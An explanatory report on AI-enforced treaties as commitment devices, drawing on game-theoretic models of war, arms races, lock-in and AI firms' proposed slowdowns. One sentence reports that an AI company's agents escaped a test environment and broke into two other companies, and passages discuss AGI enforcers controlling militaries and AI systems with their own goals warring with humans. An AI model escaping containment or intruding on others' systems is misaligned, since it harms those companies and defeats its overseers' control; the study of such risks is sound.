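# AI-enforced permanent agreements: why rivals might want them and whether they would last

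## What an AI-enforced arrangement is, and what makes a promise credible

An AI-enforced arrangement is a treaty, settlement or rule upheld by an enforcer, which is one or more AI systems with the power to prevent or punish breaches. Researchers have proposed such arrangements to get around a problem much older than AI. For example, two hostile states may each keep a large arsenal even though both governments know they would be safer and richer if both disarmed. Each stays armed because it cannot be sure the other would disarm, and a state that scraps its weapons while its rival hides some is worse off than when it started.

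Some invented figures make the difficulty exact. Let the numbers stand for how well each state does.

| | State B disarms | State B stays armed |
|---|---|---|
| State A disarms | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| State A stays armed | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If both sides disarm, their payoffs total 6, compared with 2 without a deal. The difference of 4 is the surplus, or the total gain from a deal. Promises alone will not secure it, because A does better by staying armed whether B disarms (4 against 3) or stays armed (1 against 0), and B has the same incentive. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the simplest case of a commitment problem, in which a deal that all sides prefer fails because at least one side would later gain by breaking it.

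Some arms races may not fit this pattern. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) models the race to build superintelligent AI as a trust dilemma, in which no state would want to build the technology if it could trust, even to a limited extent, that the others were not building it. In the table, that means cutting the cheater's 4 to, say, 2. A state facing a disarmed rival would then prefer to disarm too, and would stay armed only out of fear. Reliable inspection might be enough to end such a race, so the paper expects little need for enforcement. The need for an enforcer therefore depends on how tempting a breach would be to a state that knows its rival has complied.

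### Credibility

Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could reassure rivals who fear what it might do with powerful AI. They count a commitment as credible if adversaries believe that the state will uphold it. Game theory supplies a stricter test, which they trace to Reinhard Selten's work of 1975: a promise deserves belief only if keeping it will be in the promiser's interest when the time comes. State A's signature on a disarmament treaty fails this test, since the signature changes none of the numbers in the table. (Patell and Guest allow that real governments may sometimes believe a promise that fails it.)

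To make a promise credible, a promiser has to change the situation in which it will later choose. A commitment, in this narrower sense, is a step that removes or penalises one's own later options so that others can rely on what one will do. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling recalls hitting on the idea in graduate school, while reading reviews of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, that a bargainer may gain a hold over an opponent through "the power to bind oneself".

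Penalising an option is different from removing it. Suppose A faced a 2-point penalty for staying armed after B had disarmed. Cheating would then bring A 2 points instead of 4, which is less than the 3 from keeping the deal, so B could believe A's promise. Patell and Guest, following the literature, call this "tying hands". Their main example is a public vow that would damage a government's reputation if broken. They call a step that removes the option altogether a "foreclosure guarantee".

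The choice between the two matters most where one side might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others. Patell and Guest doubt that AI will give any state such a lead, because the state would also have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to below disastrous levels. But a rival that fears such a lead will want reassurance even if the lead never comes, and penalties look like a weak way to provide it. The gain from breaking the promise could be enormous, and the states that would normally punish a breach might no longer be able to. Intentions can also change when governments change or when power makes a leader arrogant.

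A foreclosure guarantee would avoid these problems if anyone could build one. Patell and Guest imagine AI systems that would refuse to help attack another country even when their own operators ordered it. The guarantee would have to carry over to later systems, so each generation would help build the next only if the next had the same restriction. Patell and Guest consider this extremely hard, and dangerous even if it worked, because the same technique could lock in malicious principles as easily as good ones.

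Self-binding can also fail when the commitment is unconditional. If A disarms irrevocably whatever B does, B stays armed and gets 4, while A gets 0. If A instead commits to disarm if and only if B does, B gets 3 by disarming and 1 by staying armed, so it disarms. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) makes the general point that a conditional commitment, one whose content depends on what the other side does, is enough to overcome the Prisoner's Dilemma, while an unconditional one is not. Most conditional commitment devices that societies already use probably need the consent of several parties, as legal contracts do.

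This need for conditions is part of the reason AI draws attention. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could serve as commitment devices because they could act on complicated conditions where an ordinary contract leaves gaps. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) gives an example with firms instead of states, in which AI agents that run AI companies could commit not to build systems beyond a certain level of capability without adequate safeguards, as long as their competitors do the same.

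### A recipe in four steps

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes how to set up an AI enforcer, condensing a longer argument from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's *AGI and Lock-in* (2022). Both works assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the earlier paper takes to mean AI that can perform every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. MacAskill starts with the easy case of a single dominant power, such as a country, a company or a world government, that wants to keep a constitution in force indefinitely.

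1. The dominant power aligns an AGI with the constitution, so that the AGI understands the text and has its enforcement as a goal.
2. It empowers the AGI. The AGI might run the country outright. Or the designers might build every military and police AI and robot to obey the constitution, to prevent violations and to turn to the AGI when the meaning is in dispute. Preventing violations includes watching for attempts to build armed AI systems with other loyalties.
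3. It stores copies of the AGI's neural weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the system behaves) in several places, so that the loss of one copy does no harm.
4. It reloads the original AGI from time to time to check the systems now doing the work. Those systems learn on the job, their weights change, and their goals could shift along with the weights. The original has had no chance to drift.

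MacAskill compares the last step to a Supreme Court that could conjure up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton and ask them what they meant. Unlike a written constitution, a stored AGI could answer questions about cases the drafters never imagined. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution facing a hard case could start several fresh copies of the original AGI, brief each one differently and have them debate the case. They add that it could take majority votes among many systems to cancel out random changes in their values.

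The later steps depend on the first. If the AGI's goal differs from the constitution in some way that nobody noticed, the later steps give the AGI the power to pursue the wrong goal and preserve that goal. Finnveden and colleagues wrote that alignment had no solution yet, but suspected that enough time and effort would produce one.

MacAskill then extends this to two countries, which could apply much the same procedure to a treaty. They would also need a verifiable agreement that each side would build all its police and military AI systems and robots to uphold that treaty. The agreement would have to cover all of them, because one secret force loyal to its own government would make cheating possible again. MacAskill relies on future advances in interpretability, the study of what a neural network's weights represent, and says only that such a treaty would be possible in principle. Carl Shulman,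 who co-wrote the 2022 paper, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that states would want to be sure a jointly agreed AI would not betray the project on behalf of one member.

Suppose that the two armed states had such an enforcer and could trust it. Under an ordinary treaty, B itself has to detect A's hidden weapons and then punish A, at some risk. Under the AI-enforced treaty, the security forces on A's territory would stop the breach. Neither state could then get the 4 in the table, so each would have to choose between 3 and 1.

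### Lock-in and the 2022 suggestion

Because the recipe could keep terms in force for so long, it belongs to a wider discussion of lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues define lock-in by what an informed observer could predict. A feature of the long-term future is locked in at a given time if there is notable uncertainty before then about how it will turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities have a non-trivial probability afterwards. Human extinction would be one example of lock-in.

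Under this definition, lock-in can exist even when people are able to change course. The philosopher Toby Ord had earlier described lock-in as a condition in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid that wording because it depends on deciding who is able to make a change, which is awkward when some of the relevant beings are AI systems built to dislike changing things. MacAskill adds the case of rulers who could revise the social order at any time but predictably never will. Finnveden and colleagues admit that the broader definition does not separate a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from the settled view of a society that has thought for a long time and would still listen to an objection.

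Finnveden and colleagues' paper is mainly about whether extremely stable institutions are feasible, with only a short section on whether anyone would build them. In that section, they think the expense of stability would be a smaller obstacle than getting different actors to agree. But they also speculate that lock-in technology might itself make agreement easier, which is the idea behind this report. Parties with serious disagreements, if willing to compromise on goals that represented all their interests, could jointly design AI systems with those goals and give them the means, including military means, to enforce the compromise. The ability to build AI systems with chosen goals, they write, "could provide a solution to commitment problems".

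If that is right, rivalry between states, which looks like the main barrier to lock-in, is also a reason for it. But the suggestion takes up only a few sentences, and it gives rivals a reason to want an enforcer without showing that they would want a permanent one.

### Wanting to be believed and wanting to stay in power

Rulers might also build an enforcer for reasons unrelated to trust between rivals. MacAskill argues that lock-in is fairly likely, mostly because people want to entrench their own power or ideals. His historical examples are purges and persecutions, from the Albigensian Crusade of 1209 to 1229, which killed about 200,000 Cathars, to the Khmer Rouge. He argues that staying in power helps people whatever they value, and that declining to lock in one's values may even look reckless if fascists could take over later. He gives only one sentence to how treaties benefit both parties,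 saying that they could avoid the waste of economic conflict or war and need not last indefinitely.

The two wishes call for different arrangements. A ruler who seeks entrenchment wants terms that will hold even if subjects, successors or perhaps the ruler later want to change them. A state that wants a rival to believe its promises needs terms that hold for as long as the rival has something to fear. Patell and Guest note that this may not be long, because a rival that expects to catch up or gain some other advantage needs reassurance only until the strategic situation changes. The history of purges is good evidence that people try to entrench themselves, but it offers little evidence of how long two wary states would choose to be bound.

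If two governments signed a treaty guaranteeing each other's hold on power, it would be both a credible promise between them and a form of entrenchment against everyone they govern. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* raises the general concern that better cooperation among some parties may come at the expense of those left out.

### Binding and irreversible

An arrangement is binding if no single party can profitably break or leave it, and irreversible if even all the parties acting together can no longer undo it. A signed contract to sell a house is binding because a buyer who walks away loses the deposit and a seller who accepts a better offer faces a lawsuit, so each can rely on the other. It is not irreversible, because the buyer and seller can cancel it if both change their minds. An agreement to demolish the house becomes irreversible once the house has been torn down.

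The two armed states need the first property to collect their surplus, because State A fears that B will rearm alone. A has much less reason to fear a rule that lets them end the treaty only by mutual consent, since A would have a veto. A government has more reason to fear that rule if it does not trust its successors with the veto or expects its rival to bully it into consenting.

An enforcer could have either property, depending on its design. Finnveden and colleagues describe institutions that would be stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Two states could similarly build an enforcer that accepted any amendment signed by both governments and resisted all other attempts to change the terms. The amendment clause would be stored in the original system, and the check in step four would protect it along with everything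 else stored there. Without the clause, the same check would treat an amendment that both governments wanted as a breach to prevent.

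## Why rivals fight or race when promises cannot bind them

The two armed states in the disarmament table could either keep their weapons or scrap them, but real rivals can also use them. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why rivals ever go to war, since fighting destroys lives and wealth. Whatever the outcome of a war, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand without fighting.

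Fearon illustrates this with two people who have $100 to divide. Either can start a fight, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 on average to each ($50 in expected winnings minus the $20 cost), so both prefer any split that leaves each with more than $30. More generally, suppose side A would win a war with probability p, and the war would cost A and B fractions a and b of the prize. Both sides then prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between p − a and p + b. He calls this interval the bargaining range. It gets wider as war gets more costly, and it exists even when one side is far stronger than the other.

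If such a range always exists, an explanation of war has to show what kept the two sides from finding a settlement or from relying on it. Some familiar explanations are incomplete because they do not show this. The lack of a world government leaves states free to fight, but does not explain why they would choose to when a settlement would serve them better. A leader's expectation of gaining more from a war than would be lost in it does not explain that choice either. Fearon found two explanations strong. One is that each side has private information about its own strength or resolve and a reason to lie about it. The other is a commitment problem like the one in the disarmament table. He found a third explanation, that the stakes cannot be divided, less convincing.

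### How a shift in power can start a war

A commitment problem can cause a war between two states that agree on every fact. Suppose they dispute a territory that yields 1 per period to whoever holds it. Both value a payoff next period at 0.9 of the same payoff now (a discount factor of 0.9), so holding the territory for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on, or 10. In a war, each side loses 1 and the winner keeps the whole territory for ever. If they fight now, each wins with probability 0.5, but from next period on the rising state would win with probability 0.8 and the declining state with 0.2.

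For the declining state, fighting now is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4. If it waits, a war next period will be worth only 0.2 × 10 − 1 = 1 to it, the same as getting 0.1 per period forever. The rising state can then take 0.9 of the territory's yield from then on, and the declining state will accept it. The most the rising state can credibly offer for waiting is the whole yield this period. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9, so the declining state fights.

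Both sides lose by this. The war is also worth 4 to the rising state, so between them they get 8 out of a possible 10. A binding deal that gave the declining state any fixed share between 0.4 and 0.6 per period would beat war for both and save the missing 2. The rising state would gladly promise such a share today. But next period it will be able to take 0.9, and both of them know it. (A fixed share has to hold in every later period, though a deal that paid the declining state more at the start could expire sooner.)

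Fearon stresses that the declining state in this model attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it expects an attack later. The model contains no hatred, greed or misunderstanding, so better diplomacy would not help.

The result does not depend on letting the rising state dictate terms next period and keep everything that peace saves. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives a condition that applies no matter who makes the offers. Next period the rising state can get 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 by fighting, so it will not accept less than 7. That leaves at best 3 for the declining state, which makes waiting worth 1 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.7, much more than 1.9 but still less than 4.

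Powell's general condition compares two quantities. Let F be what the rising state can secure by fighting now, F′ what it will be able to secure by fighting next period, G what the declining state can secure by fighting now, V the value of the whole prize and δ the discount factor. Bargaining is sure to break down when

δF′ − F > V − (F + G).

The left side measures how fast power is shifting, and the right side is the surplus from not fighting. In the example, the shift is 0.9 × 7 − 4 = 2.3, which exceeds the surplus of 10 − 8 = 2, so there is a war.

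Whether the two states can settle depends on both the size and the speed of the shift. If the declining state's chance of winning were going to fall only from 0.5 to 0.45, waiting could be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15, enough for the two to settle. They could also settle if its chance fell to 0.2 in five equal steps of 0.06. The rising state would have to give up 94 per cent of the yield in the first period and less in each later one, but the declining state would never do better by fighting. If the chance fell to 0.2 all at once, the rising state would not have time to give up enough to prevent a fight.

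Powell shows that the same condition covers two other commitment problems that Fearon had treated separately. One arises when striking first brings an advantage. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. A state that negotiates in this situation gives the other side a chance to strike first, so power shifts against it as soon as talks begin. Repeated dealings do not help, because the victim of a successful attack will not survive to retaliate.

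The other arises when the thing in dispute is itself a source of strength. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to cede some small islands to the Soviet Union, largely because it could not trust Stalin not to use them to demand more. Fearon later found that this kind of bargaining leads to war only if a small concession, such as a mountain pass, can bring a sudden jump in military strength. Powell adds that the jump must be fairly large if war destroys a fixed fraction of the prize. If war destroys a fifth, for example, the probability of winning must jump by at least 0.25.

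The historical evidence in both papers consists of examples the theorists chose. The best-known is from 1914, when German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Fearon writes that a Russian promise to stay out of the Balkans once Russia was stronger would have been "so obviously unenforceable as to not be worth proposing". But the Germans also seem to have hoped that Russia would back down in the July crisis, so he concludes that fear of decline made Germany more willing to risk war but did not cause the war by itself.

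States have sometimes dealt with such shifts without an enforcer. Under the old European practice of compensation, a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals gain some too, which preserved the balance of power. In Fearon's model, a rising state may want to limit its own new strength because doing so can keep it from being attacked.

Powell describes another route to war that needs no shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may decide that one war to remove the threat is cheaper than arming against it for ever. President Eisenhower considered this in 1953, when he wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely might drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. An enforced disarmament treaty would remove this motive as well, since neither side would have to keep paying for deterrence.

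### Elites and factions

The same logic applies within a country. In papers published in 2000 and 2001, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson studied a rich elite facing a poor majority that can threaten revolution only at certain moments, such as a deep economic crisis. The elite would rather share its wealth than lose all of it, so it promises years of redistribution. But the poor know that the threat will fade when the crisis passes, and that the elite can then stop paying. They are in the same position as the declining state. If their chance of a successful revolution were 0.5 this year and 0.2 from next year on, with the other numbers unchanged, they would revolt now, even though both sides would be better off with steady redistribution.

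In Acemoglu and Robinson's account, the elite solves this problem by giving the poor the vote. Redistribution then no longer depends on the elite keeping its promise, because the people who benefit from it help to set taxes. Handing over power makes the promise credible without a third party to enforce it. A democratic majority can face the same problem, however. When conditions favour a coup, it may want to promise the rich low taxes, but it cannot bind itself to keep taxes low once the danger has passed. Powell counts this work among several models in which large, rapid shifts in power produce costly conflict.

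His own model of domestic factions poses a harder problem for anyone hoping to prevent wars with a treaty between states. Suppose the faction ruling a state has a 0.4 chance of staying in power if it makes peace and a 0.9 chance if it fights and wins. Whichever faction rules keeps 0.8 of what the state has and leaves 0.2 to the other. The state would win a war with probability 0.5, and the war would destroy a fifth of the prize. Fighting is then worth 0.5 × 0.8 × (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 0.30 of the prize, to the ruling faction. A peace that gave its state a share x would be worth 0.44x to the faction, so it would need x to be at least 0.67. The rival state will not concede more than 0.6, so the states go to war.

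If each state acted as a single unit, both would accept any share between 0.4 and 0.6. The war happens because the opposition at home cannot commit to looking after the rulers if they make peace and lose office. An AI system that enforced only the treaty between the states would not solve this problem, but the rulers might sign if it also kept them in power.

### Striking first over AI

Advanced AI could produce large, rapid shifts in power. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Simon Goldstein applies Fearon's model to a conflict between humans and AI systems with their own goals. He gives three reasons the balance of power might shift too fast for a bargain to hold: AI capabilities grow with computing power and data, steady increases in these inputs can bring sudden jumps in ability, and AI systems might improve themselves. One of his remedies is to cap improvements in AI capabilities,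 much as Fearon's rising state could limit itself. By the same argument, an AI enforcer that had its own goals and kept getting more capable would be a rising power whose promises humans had reason to doubt.

States fear that a rival about to build far more capable AI will soon be able to dictate terms. The size of that shift in power is disputed, and Patell and Guest, for example, doubt that AI will give any state a decisive strategic advantage. But a state can have reason to start a preventive war even if its rival would not gain such an advantage. In the worked example, the declining state attacks even though it would still have a one-in-five chance of winning a later war. How quickly power shifts compared with how quickly states can negotiate may matter more than whether the leader ends up dominant. In 2026, AI is advancing over months, while arms-control talks have often taken years.

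Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in 2025, and the AI Futures Project in 2026, described how the United States and China might sustain cooperation on AI by threatening to sabotage or destroy each other's data centres. If the threat worked, neither state would make the dash for superiority that causes the trouble. But Powell's condition suggests that a less damaging way to attack could make an attack more likely. Suppose a strike on data centres could settle the contest as decisively as a war, but did 0.2 of damage to each side instead of 1. Avoiding a fight would then save less, so the declining state would be sure to attack if its chance of winning were about to fall from 0.5 to below about 0.40. When the damage is 1, that threshold is about 0.23.

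If the race is only a trust dilemma, as *The Manhattan Trap* argues, there should be less to fear. Fearon considered a game of this kind, in which each state would attack only if it expected the other to attack. He found it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate if nothing else stood in their way, since they could simply talk. On his view, a trust dilemma that persists despite talks would be a sign of another problem, such as hidden progress or a real temptation to cheat.

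### AI firms that would slow down if their rivals did

The leading AI companies have been talking publicly about slowing down. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. An interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would prefer that as well, but "it's very hard to have an enforceable agreement".

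In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary. Fortune (2026) listed Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the signatories. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), the signatories acknowledged that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. According to an analysis published by Fudan University, Anthropic similarly argued in a report that summer that a lab that paused alone would fall behind without making the world much safer. Anthropic therefore wanted any pause to cover well-resourced labs in several countries and to include effective verification.

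*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) separates steps a company can take alone from those that require coordination. Anthropic committed on its own to giving outside evaluators ongoing access, much like an employee's, so that they could check its safety practices and commitments. This makes its conduct easier to see, but limits on the pace of progress, which would make it lose ground to rivals if it acted alone, come in later steps that depend on others. Those steps require coordination first among companies in democratic countries, some of which would be legally difficult without government support, and then among governments, including authoritarian ones.

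These statements are weaker evidence than they look. A company that intended to race would also have reason to say it would stop if everyone else did, since saying so requires little sacrifice and may slow its rivals. Critics of the proposals have also warned that government intervention could mainly protect the incumbent firms. Companies do sometimes hold back unilaterally. OpenAI paused its own model training after its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into at least two other companies, but a short pause after an accident sacrifices much less than a lasting slowdown.

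OpenAI's 2018 charter contains an unenforced promise. OpenAI pledged to stop competing with, and start assisting, any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. The charter left the details to case-by-case agreements, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. OpenAI did not name an outside judge to decide whether a rival was safety-conscious or how close it was, and the charter sets no penalty for breaking the pledge. The pledge would also apply just when a rival was about to win and OpenAI had the most to lose by keeping it. OpenAI may have been sincere, but a competitor would have been unwise to slow down in reliance on the pledge.

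#### When watching each other is enough

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would stop developing a technology without any agreement. Each firm continues until it decides to stop for good. A firm earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. Whenever the leading firm develops its technology further, it risks a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm therefore weighs the proportional gain in profits from further development against that risk. If another month of work would raise its future profits by 3 per cent and carry a 2 per cent risk of disaster, it continues. If the risk were 4 per cent, it would want to stop, provided that its rival stopped too.

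If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a firm would stop if its rival's technology stayed fixed. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too. This result can fail when news of a stop travels slowly, because the firm that stops first lets its rival advance unopposed. There are then equilibria (patterns of behaviour from which neither firm gains by departing alone) in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain.

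Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each firm also suspects its rival is reckless and will never stop. With low trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With intermediate trust, the firms may stop at once or race to disaster, depending on what each expects of the other. With high trust, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Better monitoring does not always help, because a firm that will soon learn whether its rival has stopped may prefer to wait and let the rival go first. At intermediate trust, speeding up detection can at first eliminate the equilibrium in which both stop early, and restore it only with further increases in speed.

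A second model, published two months later in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), lets firms slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and disaster is possible only when the leading firm's capabilities are ahead of it. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced, and by 5 per cent if they developed at half speed to keep pace with safety research. If they start level with safety research, both firms do better by keeping pace when racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 5 per cent a year, which is the growth they give up.

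Whether the firms race depends on how high the risk is. When it is low, they race. When it is intermediate, both racing and pacing are equilibria, so the outcome depends on what the firms expect of each other. When it is high, pacing is an equilibrium and racing is not. The firms in the model count only their own lost profits. If they also cared about the harm a disaster would do to others, they would hold back more readily.

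Pacing becomes harder to sustain when firms can hide their best systems. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag between developing a capability and deploying it, which is when a rival can first see it. With a longer lag, a firm that races ahead can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This worry is realistic, because AI companies do keep stronger models in-house than they release. It also makes Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators access more useful than it might seem.

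These models suggest that rival AI firms need inspectors more than an enforcer when a lead brings only higher profits, as it does in both. A cheated firm stays in business, and in the second model it can also resume the race, whereas Fearon's gunslingers get no second chance. If a lead in AI could permanently eliminate a rival, someone would have to be able to stop a breach as well as detect it.

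### Where an enforcer would not help

A perfect enforcer would not prevent every war, because some wars begin before there is any deal to enforce. Suppose again that the prize is worth 10 and the odds of victory are always even, but that an enforcer would uphold any agreement. State A would suffer losses of 1 in a war, so fighting is worth 4 to it. A does not know whether State B is resolute, in which case B's losses would also be 1 and fighting would be worth 4 to it, or not resolute, in which case its losses would be 3 and fighting would be worth 2. A believes there is a 70 per cent chance that B is not resolute. Offering B a deal worth 4 guarantees peace and leaves A with 6. Offering only 2 leaves A with 8 if B accepts and a war worth 4 if B refuses, or 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.8 on average. A therefore makes the lower offer, and a resolute B fights. B cannot prevent this by announcing that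 it is resolute, because A knows it would say the same if it were not.

Fearon's example of this problem is the war between Russia and Japan in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain of victory, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan even odds if it attacked immediately. Japan knew far more about the forces in the region, but the Russians had no reason to believe boasts about the Japanese army, and explaining the war plan would have spoiled it. An AI developer with a secret lead has much the same problem, because proving the lead might reveal how to copy it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which proposes a treaty to delay superintelligence until it can be developed safely, concedes that verification could leak sensitive information.

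It is debatable how much private information contributes to war. Powell thinks it explains long wars badly. Of the 123 civil wars that began between 1945 and 1999, 70 lasted at least five years and 39 at least ten, and after that long the fighters usually know each other's strength and resolve quite well. He also points out that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it learned more about what Hitler wanted. Fearon himself knew of no clear case in which a leader took an opponent's toughness in a crisis as a sign that the opponent was militarily stronger than expected, although leaders often revise their beliefs about an opponent's resolve. If Powell is right, enforcement would address a large part of the problem, but these arguments rest on selected cases, and nobody can test whether a trusted enforcer would have prevented war in 1939.

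Enforcement can help rivals avoid war even when the prize cannot be divided, as with a throne or being the first to build superintelligent AI. Fearon noted that states could still compensate the loser, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots, and he doubted that many disputes are indivisible by nature. Powell argues that such disputes are really commitment problems. Suppose two states with even odds of victory toss a coin for a prize worth 10. The toss is worth 5 to each on average, while a war is worth only 4. But the loser of the toss has nothing and can still expect 4 from fighting, so it fights. Both states would therefore gain by agreeing before the toss to let an enforcer hold them to the result.

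Rivals that value each other's losses may prefer war to any binding agreement. Fearon assumes that fighting itself is a net loss for both sides, and says that the puzzle would disappear for states that enjoyed fighting for its own sake. *The Puzzle of War*, an introduction to his model, also includes "unreasonable" preferences among the causes of war. To add spite to the worked example, suppose that each side counts every 1 that its rival loses as a gain of k for itself. Without spite (k = 0), both sides prefer any binding share between 0.4 and 0.6 per period to war. With k = 0.5, the range narrows to between about 0.47 and 0.53. With k = 1, only 0.5 remains, and that deal is no better than fighting. With any higher k, no share is acceptable to both sides, so they would reach no agreement even with a perfectly trustworthy enforcer.

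A wish to stay ahead can look like this kind of spite, because one side can lead only if the other is behind. Anthropic has argued that democracies, not authoritarian regimes, must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for China's ruling party to catch up. Its stated reason is that the leaders can shape the rules and norms that govern AI systems. A state that wants a lead for that reason might accept a smaller one in exchange for rules it could rely on. If both sides valued the lead for its own sake, however, they would have nothing to gain from a deal.

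## Dividing the future before anyone knows who will win

In Fearon's model, two states gain from a settlement because it spares them the destruction of war. They can also gain because a settlement removes a risk, even if the winner could take everything without fighting. Similarly, a homeowner and an insurer can both benefit from an insurance policy agreed before either knows whether lightning will strike the house, but no insurer will sell that policy after the strike.

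Fin Moorhouse's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (Forethought, 2026) applies this reasoning to an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI would speed up technological progress so much that one power might gain a decisive strategic advantage. While neither the United States nor China knows which of them would gain it, each has reason to promise the other a share of whatever it wins. Once one of them has won, it has nothing to gain by sharing. Moorhouse concludes that rivals will make such deals "early, or never".

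The idea predates the essay. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) argued in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* that most people and organisations would benefit from an "insurance-like scheme" to redistribute some of the gains from superintelligence, since nobody yet knows who will build it. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) wrote in Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that a state should prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of future power and resources to a 20 per cent chance of having all of them. They applied the same reasoning within a country. Almost every American might agree today that no small group should be able to seize the government, but anyone who later realises they could do so will have less reason to agree.

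### The great-power example

In Moorhouse's example, the United States and China each control 10 units of resources today. Without a deal, one will gain a decisive strategic advantage and control 10,000 units, and the other will fall to 1. Each has an even chance of winning. With a binding deal, each would get 5,000.

The gamble pays 5,000.5 units on average, so a state that valued every unit equally would see no reason to sign. Moorhouse assumes instead that both states care about the order of magnitude of what they control, so that going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000. The utility of r units is then log₁₀(r), which makes 10,000 units worth 4 and a single unit worth 0. The gamble is worth 2, the same as a guaranteed 100 units, while the even split guarantees each side 5,000 units, fifty times as many.

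Both countries can prefer a deal even when one is more likely to win. If p is the probability that the United States wins, the gamble has a utility of 4p for the United States and 4(1 − p) for China. The least each would accept instead is therefore 10^(4p) guaranteed units for the United States and 10^(4(1−p)) for China. Half the total has a utility of log₁₀(5,000), or about 3.70, so the United States accepts an even split if 4p is no more than 3.70, and China accepts if 4(1 − p) is no more than 3.70. Both conditions hold when p is between about 0.08 and 0.92. Outside that range, a deal has to favour the leader. At p = 0.99, the United States would demand about 91 per cent of the total, and China would settle for about 0.01 per cent.

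Moorhouse measures the surplus as the number of units left over after each side has received its minimum:

S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1−p)).

The surplus is 9,800 units at even odds, 6,016 when one side has a 0.9 chance of winning, and 879 when it has a 0.99 chance. The formula does not determine how the two sides would divide it. At even odds, any split between 1:99 and 99:1 is better for both sides than the gamble.

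### What waiting costs

Waiting shrinks the surplus on average, whatever the odds are now, though a state that has fallen behind might hope to get better terms if its luck turns. Suppose that the United States has a 0.8 chance of winning, and that news due next year will move this to either 0.95 or 0.65 with equal probability. (The average has to stay at 0.8, because if the two states expected the news to raise the figure, they should have raised it already.) The surplus is 8,409 units today. It would be 3,689 at 0.95 and 9,577 at 0.65, an average of 6,633. Moorhouse proves the general result from the shape of S(p), which curves downwards everywhere, so a move away from even odds always reduces the surplus by more than an equal move towards them increases it.

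The leader may still want to wait. If the two states would always divide the surplus equally, the United States would get 5,789 units by signing today. By waiting it would get either 8,154 or 5,186, a gamble it values the same as a guaranteed 6,503. China would get 4,211 today, and it values waiting at only 2,981. Together, the two values of waiting come to 9,484, less than the 10,000 units available to divide today. China can therefore offer the United States 6,700 to sign now and keep 3,300, and each would prefer this to waiting.

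Economists call the loss of insurance through early news the Hirshleifer effect. Hirshleifer (1971) showed that risk-averse traders would pay an outsider to wait until they had traded before revealing which of two possible futures would come about. He added that in economies that produce goods as well as trade them, early news also helps people invest in the right things, and this gain must be weighed against the lost insurance. Moorhouse's example leaves out any such gain, because the prize is 10,000 units whatever anybody learns. Real governments would probably learn something useful by waiting, such as what the resources were good for.

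### How much depends on risk aversion

Most of the gain in the example comes from assuming that a state values resources logarithmically. The table below keeps the same gamble and changes only how a state values resources. Moorhouse uses the square root, which implies milder risk aversion, in a smaller example elsewhere in the essay.

| How the state values resources | Guaranteed units worth as much as the gamble at even odds | Highest chance of winning at which it accepts half |
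|---|---|---|
| Logarithm | 100 | 0.92 |
| Square root | 2,550 | 0.70 |
| Linear (every unit counts equally) | 5,000.5 | just under 0.50 |
| Linear, and conflict destroys a fifth of the winner's prize | 4,000.5 | 0.62 |

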